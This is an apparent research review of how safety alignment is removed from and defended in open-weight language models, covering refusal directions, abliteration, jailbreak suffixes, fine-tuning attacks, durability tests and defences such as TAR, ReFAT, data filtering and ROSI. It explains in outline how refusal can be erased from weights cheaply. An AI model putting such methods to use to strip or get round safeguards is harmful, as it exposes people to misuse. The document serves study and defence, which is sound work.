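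Models also seem to keep recognizing harmful requests after at least one form of disalignment. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its activations at the end of such requests still marked them as harmful, almost as strongly as before. But the refusal representation barely changed either, so the result may only show that this kind of fine-tuning changes little inside the model, not that it spares recognition in particular. A direct edit to the weights could also be more or less disruptive than fine-tuning. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support, because amplifying a signal still present in models fine-tuned to ignore safety could restore refusal.

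The evidence for separate encoding comes from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. "Recognition" here means only that a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Some persuasive rewordings also made recognition fail, by moving harmful requests' activations closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one.

### Jailbreaks, unlearning and over-refusal

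Three other interventions can resemble disalignment in their effect on a model's behavior. A jailbreak prompt also produces harmful answers. Unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, can seem to weaken its protection against misuse if one counts only refusals, because the model may attempt an answer it can no longer give correctly. An edit meant to reduce over-refusal also makes a model refuse less often.

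| Intervention | Changes weights? | Refusal of harmful requests | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disalignment | Yes | Falls across subjects | Intended to stay |
| Jailbreak prompt | No | Falls while the prompt is in use | Stays, though answers may be worse |
| Unlearning | Yes | Need not change | Intended to fall on one subject |
| Edit against over-refusal | Yes | Intended to stay | Intended to stay |

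A jailbreak and a weight edit that removes safety alignment may act on the same internal signal. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text added to a request, in a small Qwen model. The suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, and the activations came to resemble those for harmless requests. This suppression ends when the suffix is removed, whereas an edited model never produces the signal, whatever the prompt.

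Unlearning and disalignment have nearly opposite aims. If unlearning fully succeeded, removing refusal afterwards would produce a model that complies with requests but lacks the unlearned knowledge. Distinguishing disalignment from a correction of over-refusal requires separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, because both can reduce mistaken refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing a safety-related direction drove mistaken refusals towards zero but also greatly reduced justified ones.

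### How small a part of the model controls refusal

Wei and colleagues looked for the weights in Llama 2 Chat that contribute to safety but not to general ability. They found that about 3% of the weights fit this description, as did about 2.5% of the rank-one components that make up the weight matrices. Removing either set raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while the average score on six language tests, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5.

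A drop in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 is smaller than one might expect, but it would remove almost two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. Guessing would average about 0.375, because three of the six tests offer two options and the other three offer four. A milder version left accuracy at 0.58, and the model complied with 71% of harmful requests under standard conditions.

Arditi and colleagues studied activations instead of individual weights in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. The models refused harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous. The erasure can be made permanent by building a projection into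 the weights, like those that remove gender information.

The table gives scores before and after this edit for the largest model in each family. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
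| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

No model lost more than 0.7 points on GSM8K. This is the most reassuring result about capability, because GSM8K requires the model to work through several steps instead of choosing from listed answers. TruthfulQA scores fell in every case. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore be partly a direct effect of removing refusal rather than a loss of knowledge, but answers about conspiracy theories are still less reliable.

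### One direction or several

Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports entire cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations Σ λᵢbᵢ of some basis vectors bᵢ in which no coefficient λᵢ is negative. For example, two basis vectors at right angles produce a cone that fills a quarter of a plane. The paper also identifies several directions whose effects stay separate even after nonlinear interactions between layers, which is a stricter condition than being perpendicular.

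Joad and colleagues widened the question to eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Some concerned safety, such as declining to help with a crime. Others were responses to requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds were clearly distinct when compared by cosine. Pairs typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

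Yet adding any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, in most cases to nearly 100%. The directions differed mainly in how they made a model word its refusals. One led a model to stress that it was not human, another to say that it did not understand, and a third to give moral objections. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style.

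Removing directions gave less uniform results. When the researchers removed a safety direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but 30% to 50% of the refusals of incomplete, impossible or humanising requests remained. On a pool that mixed all eleven kinds of refusal, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the near disappearance of safety refusals. Removing a direction estimated from all eleven kinds reversed 70% to 87%. The effect of removing a refusal direction evidently depends on which refusals the researchers used to estimate it.

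The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal of the harmful requests they tested. They call their paper an existence proof and say that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could represent refusal, harm or danger. Later results show that other directions can also control refusal and that models have more than one kind of refusal, so the idea that one direction contains everything a model has learned about refusing has lost support. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, adds that the original demonstration was in English.

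### Why deletion might leave capability intact

The results suggest more generally that deleting safety from a model can leave its capability nearly intact if safety is a small, separable part of the model. This inference depends on four premises.

1. Refusal of harmful requests depends on a small part of the model.
2. Other abilities depend little on that part.
3. An edit can change it without changing much else.
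4. The knowledge needed to answer lies elsewhere and remains usable.

In the models that researchers have tested, there is good evidence that changing a small part of the model can remove refusal, although "small" depends on the unit. Three per cent of a model with 7 billion weights is about 200 million weights. Removing one direction out of thousands of dimensions alters many matrices. Zhao and colleagues typically transferred between 0.012% and 0.24% of a model's weights. None of these figures shows that refusal resides only in the part that changed, because changing one part can block behavior that other parts produce. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger models or for the best proprietary ones.

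The weaker premise is that safety is independent of a model's other abilities, and it can fail even when the part of the model removed is small. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for safety, without sparing those that also mattered for general ability, average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing just the most important of 4,096 rank-one components reduced it to 0.38. Both scores are roughly what guessing would achieve. The models also scored as completely unsafe, but the study identified refusals by their standard phrases, so it counted nonsense as compliance. Wei and colleagues suspect that damage to the models' language ability undermined the safety mechanism.

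The part of the model most important for safety is also needed for general ability, so only the safety-related weights that general ability does not need can be separated out. Removing these weights from Llama 2 Chat was enough to disable most refusals, but it may not be enough in every model. In Llama 3 8B, deleting safety-related weights lowered MMLU by more than five points while the model kept refusing.

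The precision of an edit depends partly on the method. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the direction of Arditi and colleagues with one optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the original direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, a much larger drop than any in the table above. Removing the optimised direction cut it to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised version avoided about 40% of the loss on average, so at least that share of the damage came from imprecision and was avoidable. In many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidate directions found by the original method were unusable because their side effects were too large.

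The remaining premise, about knowledge, is the hardest to check because researchers can't easily verify whether a dangerous answer is correct, and MMLU and GSM8K contain few questions like the ones models refuse to answer.

### Compliance without competence

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making harmless subjects forbidden. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. They also reworded problems so that existing safety training would apply, asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb instead of one plus one. Their jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost,

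JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil)/BaseUtil,

where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If a model first solved 90% of problems and now solves 45% of those it answers, the tax is 50%.

The tax reached 92% for mathematics, which would reduce an original accuracy of 90% to about 7%. Methods that rewrote the request heavily had the highest tax, while some others had almost none despite bypassing refusals about as often. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) similarly reports that the jailbreaks that made aligned models most willing to answer forbidden requests also made an unaligned model worse at answering them, and made aligned models worse at harmless tasks. Many automatic judges did not detect this decline because they gave too much weight to willingness to answer.

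These figures are for prompts and don't carry over directly to edited weights. An edited model receives the request in its original words, so it isn't confused by a heavily rewritten question. Any loss of ability would have to come from the edit itself, and the GSM8K scores suggest that this loss can be small. Some jailbreaks recover nearly all of a model's ability in mathematics, which also supports the premise that training a model to refuse hides its knowledge without destroying it. However, an instruction or a round of fine-tuning that makes a model refuse arithmetic may not resemble a developer's full safety training, and school mathematics is a poor substitute for a long and dangerous project.

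Removing refusal does not give a model knowledge it never had. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did more than remove refusal. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of concern in both fields.

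### Who is affected

A company that keeps a model's weights private prevents outsiders from editing them, and it can monitor requests, filter answers and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, others can run and alter copies that it doesn't control. Removing the safety alignment is cheap. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assess what the model could do without its refusals.

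OpenAI followed this reasoning with gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the adversarially trained versions of the larger model and concluded that they did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near their level. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

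The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss that August, so in these two fields a leading open model was at least three and a half months behind the closed frontier, even after extra training. This estimate rests on one company's models and is more than a year old. The gap matters because it determines how long the public has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and before it appears in one whose safety alignment anyone can remove.

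As the fine-tuning result for Llama 2 shows, a business that adapts an open-weight model to harmless work can weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and its customers would have no reason to suspect it. The potential harm is greater when the model runs as an agent with access to accounts or tools, because it can then carry out a harmful request instead of only producing text.

### Research and distribution

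Removing refusal from a model helps researchers learn how the safety mechanism works and how easily it fails, and it lets developers measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. An unaligned model also serves as a baseline for checking whether a jailbreak has made a model's answers worse. Wei and colleagues defend publishing their results by arguing that the work can encourage stronger safeguards, that Llama 2's base model was already available without any, and that fine-tuning could already remove safeguards cheaply. Arditi and colleagues concede that their method slightly lowers the barrier to misuse but argue that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights.

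These arguments are stronger for publishing a finding than for distributing a finished model. A disaligned chat model reliably follows instructions, so it offers something that available base models do not. People who download one also avoid having to remove the alignment themselves, which was the only step that still required some skill. Supporters of distribution can reply that this step is now inexpensive and well documented, and that security researchers, novelists and others have legitimate uses for a model that does not refuse them. But many of those users object to mistaken refusals, and an edit that removed only those would serve them with less risk.

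Most of the research also does not depend on distributing disaligned models widely. OpenAI kept its adversarially trained versions of gpt-oss internal, and Nikolić and colleagues studied removing refusal from models trained to refuse arithmetic. Independent researchers who cannot use a laboratory's internal models have a stronger case for access to a disaligned model, because someone other than the developer should be able to check the developer's safety tests. Sharing the model with named groups under agreed conditions would meet that need without giving it to everyone.

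## Making safety alignment harder to remove

People who edit a model to strengthen refusal usually assume that nobody will alter its weights afterwards. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if removing it by altering the weights is impossible or significantly harder than usual.

A safeguard could meet this definition in three ways. The edit could fail, so that the model keeps refusing. It could remove the refusals but damage the model so badly that its answers are useless. Or it could leave a working model that answers every request but lacks dangerous knowledge. Testing for these outcomes requires measuring the refusal rate and general ability after the edit, and knowledge of the dangerous subject after someone has tried to restore it. Achieving one does not guarantee the others, since a model that never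 learned virology could still write a threatening letter once its refusals were gone.

The defence must also leave the model useful before anyone attacks it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a model whose weights were all overwritten with noise would be perfectly tamper-resistant but useless. They also assume the adversary's budget is limited, because someone willing to spend a large share of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead.

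Qi and colleagues compare the durability of a model's safeguards to the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a safeguard is durable likewise needs to state which tools it can withstand and for how long. Surviving a deliberate attack is much harder than surviving a business's ordinary fine-tuning, partly because a developer cannot recall published weights, so an attack discovered years later will still work on every copy.

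### Longer and more varied refusals

Most chat models refuse briefly and in much the same words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in a single direction, which makes it easy to remove. Removing that direction from the weights is informally called abliteration. The researchers used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuses, then briefly explains why on ethical grounds. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows results before and after abliteration.

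| Model | Refusal of harmful requests (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, longer refusals | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
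| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

The edit mostly failed on the defended models. It also did more damage to two of them, lowering their MMLU scores by about five points. The defended Qwen2.5 3B lost only half a point, so the defence does not reliably make removing alignment harm a model's capabilities. The defence itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity by about 10% to 18%. The evaluation did not measure refusals of harmless requests. A judge model classified answers as safe or unsafe, and safe answers counted as refusals. About 11% of the edited Llama model's answers were incoherent, so its 92.7% refusal rate may include some garbled text.

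Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the models' average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the edit reduced this distance by 38% in the original model and 13% in the defended one. The Llama figures fit this explanation less well. After the edit, the distance was larger in the original model (83.3) than in the defended one (61.0), yet the original refused far less often. Distance alone can't explain why the defence works.

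The variety of the refusals may matter more than their length. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and linked fragile refusals to repetitive openings. When every refusal starts alike, training pushes the weights in much the same direction each time. Stable rank measures this concentration. For a matrix with singular values σᵢ, which give its strength along perpendicular directions, it is

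Σᵢ σᵢ² / maxᵢ σᵢ².

A matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.2, and one with three equal singular values has a stable rank of 3. Labunets found that varying how refusals open could raise the stable rank of both the training updates and the resulting changes in activations. It also made refusal harder to remove by erasing directions. Abu Shairah and colleagues used refusals that begin with an overview of the topic, so the openings vary there too, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

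### Training without the refusal direction

A more direct approach is to take the refusal direction away during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their method ReFAT. For a harmful request x with refusal y, let H be the model's activations and R their refusal component. Training minimises

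−p log f(y | x, H − R) − (1 − p) log f(y | x, H),

averaged over many requests, where f is the probability the model gives to the refusal and p is how often training removes the component. When R is missing, the model can reduce its error only by relying on other signs that the request is harmful. A further term trains it to answer harmless requests, with nothing removed. Because the refusal direction shifts as the weights change, the method recalculates it every four steps.

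Yu and colleagues then removed the refusal component from the finished models and measured how often they gave harmful answers. ReFAT reduced the rate from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Ordinary training on the same refusals reduced the rate to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, respectively. Most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral therefore came from removing the component during training, while the refusal examples alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in Gemma.

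ReFAT had little effect on general ability. MMLU fell by 0.7 points in Llama and Mistral and rose slightly in Gemma. Mistral answered four percentage points fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop. The method needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. Taking lost ability and added compute together, ReFAT is the least demanding of the defences against a directional edit, but it was tested only by removing the component from activations while the model ran, not against later fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also found that protection weakened in linguistic settings unlike the instructions they had used to calculate the direction.

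The results depend on how often training removes the component. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which develops a similar method called DeepRefusal, reports that removing it with low probability left Llama 3 8B poorly defended against attacks, while a high probability made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

### Training against later fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues set out to make a safeguard survive hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack achieves less. The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

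λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

The left-hand term measures how far the simulated attacks succeed, and the right-hand term measures damage to ordinary abilities. The two λs set the terms' relative importance.

The choice of L_TR proved crucial. Maximising the attacker's error made the first few steps of fine-tuning harder, but the attacker then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead maximises the attacked model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, entropy peaks at about 11.76 (ln 128,256), when every token is equally likely. In one test, entropy stayed near this maximum for roughly the first 200 fine-tuning steps, about three times the length of the attacks in training.

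Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous subjects but are not hazardous themselves, and guessing scores 25%. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and averaged the results. The MMLU scores exclude subjects related to the restricted one.

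| Restricted subject | WMDP, no defence (%) | WMDP with TAR, before → after attacks (%) | MMLU, no defence → TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The best of the other methods in the biosecurity test scored 61.3% after the attacks, so TAR was far more resistant. However, TAR also lowered MMLU by an average of 10.6 points before any attack. A weaker setting for biosecurity kept MMLU at 62.5%, but WMDP accuracy reached 39.9% after the attacks. Compared with that setting, the stronger one lowered MMLU by 7.8 points and WMDP accuracy after the attacks by 4.7 points.

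TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the defended model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Before this fine-tuning, the defended model was less safe than the original, giving harmful answers to 31.4% of the prompts compared with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale, from 8.1 to 6.3.

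Tamirisa and colleagues also observed that when dangerous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general ability was low too. This makes removing the safeguards less worthwhile, since the attacker ends up with a poor model. But a user whose training data accidentally included restricted material could ruin a model in the same way. Fine-tuning on unrelated material still worked. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose by only two points.

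### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material from the pretraining data aims to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge that someone could later unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

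Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations. It quickly lost its effect even under harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change, so filtering also protects against accidental removal.

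Teaching the models false information about biological threats gave no convincing further benefit and often increased their scores on the real questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the invented documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination they tested protected against both supplied passages and further training. They point out that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. It could help more if the person has the right papers but cannot understand them.

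Filtering also does nothing to preserve refusal. It is much better suited to preventing harms that depend on specialised knowledge, such as weapons development, than fraud or harassment, which rely on abilities that every useful model has. Developers also can't apply it to a model that already exists. The experiments used fairly small models, trained only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so they don't show how well a much more capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what remains.

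### The dispute over durability tests

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same published model, code and settings, but randomised the order of the training examples. The original code had fixed the order, so every repeat of the test gave the same result. With different random orders, both RepNoise and TAR could fail.

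Other small changes, including a different implementation of the same training procedure and a slightly different prompt format, made the defences look much weaker. Some of these results contradicted the original claims of durability. Qi and colleagues tested only the kinds of attack that each defence was said to resist, so these were fair tests of the defences.

Random variation matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of removing a safeguard, five independent attempts give an attacker a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), even though the average result would make the safeguard look fairly strong.

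Tamirisa and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They confirmed that TAR's protection varied at 1,000 steps and traced their earlier, more favourable result to a fault in a software library that made the test reuse data orders from training. They also found restricted material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and retrained the models without it. In the corrected tests, protection was consistent across different data orders for 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from as many as 5,000 in the version Qi and colleagues examined.

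The revision answers the specific criticisms but supports the general one. TAR's scores are still averages over attacks and repeated runs, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that it protects less well against some kinds of fine-tuning. When they added one troublesome kind of attack to the training, WMDP accuracy after similar attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Known weaknesses can evidently be repaired, but such a large improvement also shows how much the defence depends on anticipating the attack. The conference version of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

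Later assessments are also cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that, in tests by outside teams, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, leaving other interventions, such as direct edits and pruning, largely unexamined. Among the defences above, longer refusals and ReFAT were tested against the removal of a direction, while TAR was tested against fine-tuning. Success against one of these attacks is weak evidence of resistance to the other. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against at least some of the possible changes to a model.

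Newer tests try to cover more of that range. *TamperBench* (2026) includes several kinds of fine-tuning as well as attacks on internal representations, because testing only the unaltered model can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *TamperTest* measures safety and capability throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after, which can show whether a model becomes useless before it becomes unsafe. Published models show no clear trend towards durability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a November comparison of models from four open-weight families with their predecessors, did not find that safety alignment was uniformly harder to remove from the newer models.

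Even a safeguard that performs as claimed may only delay removal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. At the same price per step, 500 steps would cost $10. That could still prevent accidental removal and discourage casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the greater concern. A few hundred dollars would hardly deter such actors. Each step costs more in a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether the number of steps needed also grows with model size.

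## Strengthening alignment with what the model already contains

Many open-weight models don't reliably refuse harmful requests, even when nobody has tampered with them. In tests by Abu Shairah and colleagues, the released version of Yi 6B Chat answered nearly one in five plainly harmful requests. Its owner could fine-tune it on more refusals, but editing the weights directly is quicker and needs fewer examples. The edit can amplify a signal that already leads the model to refuse, or weaken the parts of the model that produce harmful output.

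Amplifying refusal requires a usable refusal signal, which is hard to find in a model trained to ignore safety. Weakening harmful output requires that the output come from weights the model doesn't need for its other abilities. This condition is harder to meet, because a model uses many of the same weights to write a threat as to write a villain's dialogue.

### Amplifying the refusal signal

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which Abu Shairah and colleagues introduced in August 2025 in *Turning the Spell Around*, does the opposite of the projection that removes refusal. It first estimates a safety direction. The researchers run the model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each prompt. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction. They try different layers and, among the directions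 with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 on harmless requests, keep the one that produces the most refusals of harmful requests. They scale this direction to length 1 and call it ŝ.

The edit then changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α·ŝ·w̄ᵀ.

Here w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength. For an input x, the new output is

W′x = Wx + α(w̄·x)ŝ.

With α = 0.1, the edit adds 0.2 along ŝ when w̄·x = 2. When w̄·x = −2, it subtracts 0.2, which pushes the output away from refusal.

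Because w̄ is the average row, w̄·x equals the average entry of the layer's original output, Wx. The edit therefore pushes towards refusal whenever that average is positive, and the formula does not make a positive average more likely for a harmful request. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the edit as a small, consistent push for an average input. Their results suggest that pushes towards refusal outweigh pushes away from it overall, but the formula does not guarantee a push towards refusal at any single layer or token.

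ROSI was tested on nine models with ordinary safety training, using 550 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones. The tests also measured how often jailbreaks from several collections succeeded. The table shows results for six of the models, with jailbreak results from one collection, WildJailbreak.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests (%) | Compliance with benign requests (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) |
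|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 |

The jailbreak results are more informative than the refusal rates, which were already close to 100% for several models. Qwen2.5 7B refused almost every plain harmful request before the edit, but nine in ten jailbreaks worked then, and more than a third still worked afterwards. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore recommend using ROSI alongside other defences.

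General ability changed little. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.6 points in any of the nine models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell by 4.4 points in the smallest Qwen model and by more than two points in three others. TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine models, whereas they fell when Arditi and colleagues removed refusal. None of the six benchmarks requires a model to work through a problem in writing, so damage to that ability could have gone unnoticed.

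The method needs very little data. One pair of instructions raised Qwen2.5 3B's refusal rate from 89.8% to 99.1%, though ten pairs gave only 96.6% and fifty gave 99.5%. The language of the instructions can matter more. In Yi 6B Chat, a direction estimated from English prompts raised refusal of harmful Arabic requests from 34.6% to 77.8%, while one estimated from Arabic prompts raised it only to 50.9%. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of safety is less well formed or less consistent across languages. If so, amplification may help least where the model had the least safety training.

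### Models trained to ignore safety

The Dolphin models are a harder test because their developers fine-tuned them to ignore safety. In one of them, the activations for harmful and harmless requests largely overlapped, so the difference between their averages was a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, which separated the two groups of activations, and estimated the direction with the prompt in place. They then edited the weights and removed the prompt before testing.

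| Dolphin model | Refusal before edit (%) | After edit, direction found with prompt (%) | After edit, direction found without prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

Refusal rose in all four models with the prompt. Without it, the edit made three of them less safe, which shows that amplifying a direction that does not represent refusal can be dangerous. The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but in most of them this ability was clear enough to use only when an instruction brought it out.

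Compliance with benign requests stayed above 99% and benchmark scores barely changed. However, the restored refusal often failed against jailbreaks. After the edit, the Llama 3.1 8B version refused every plain harmful request, so someone who tested only those would think it was completely repaired. But 82.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded, compared with 94.0% before the edit.

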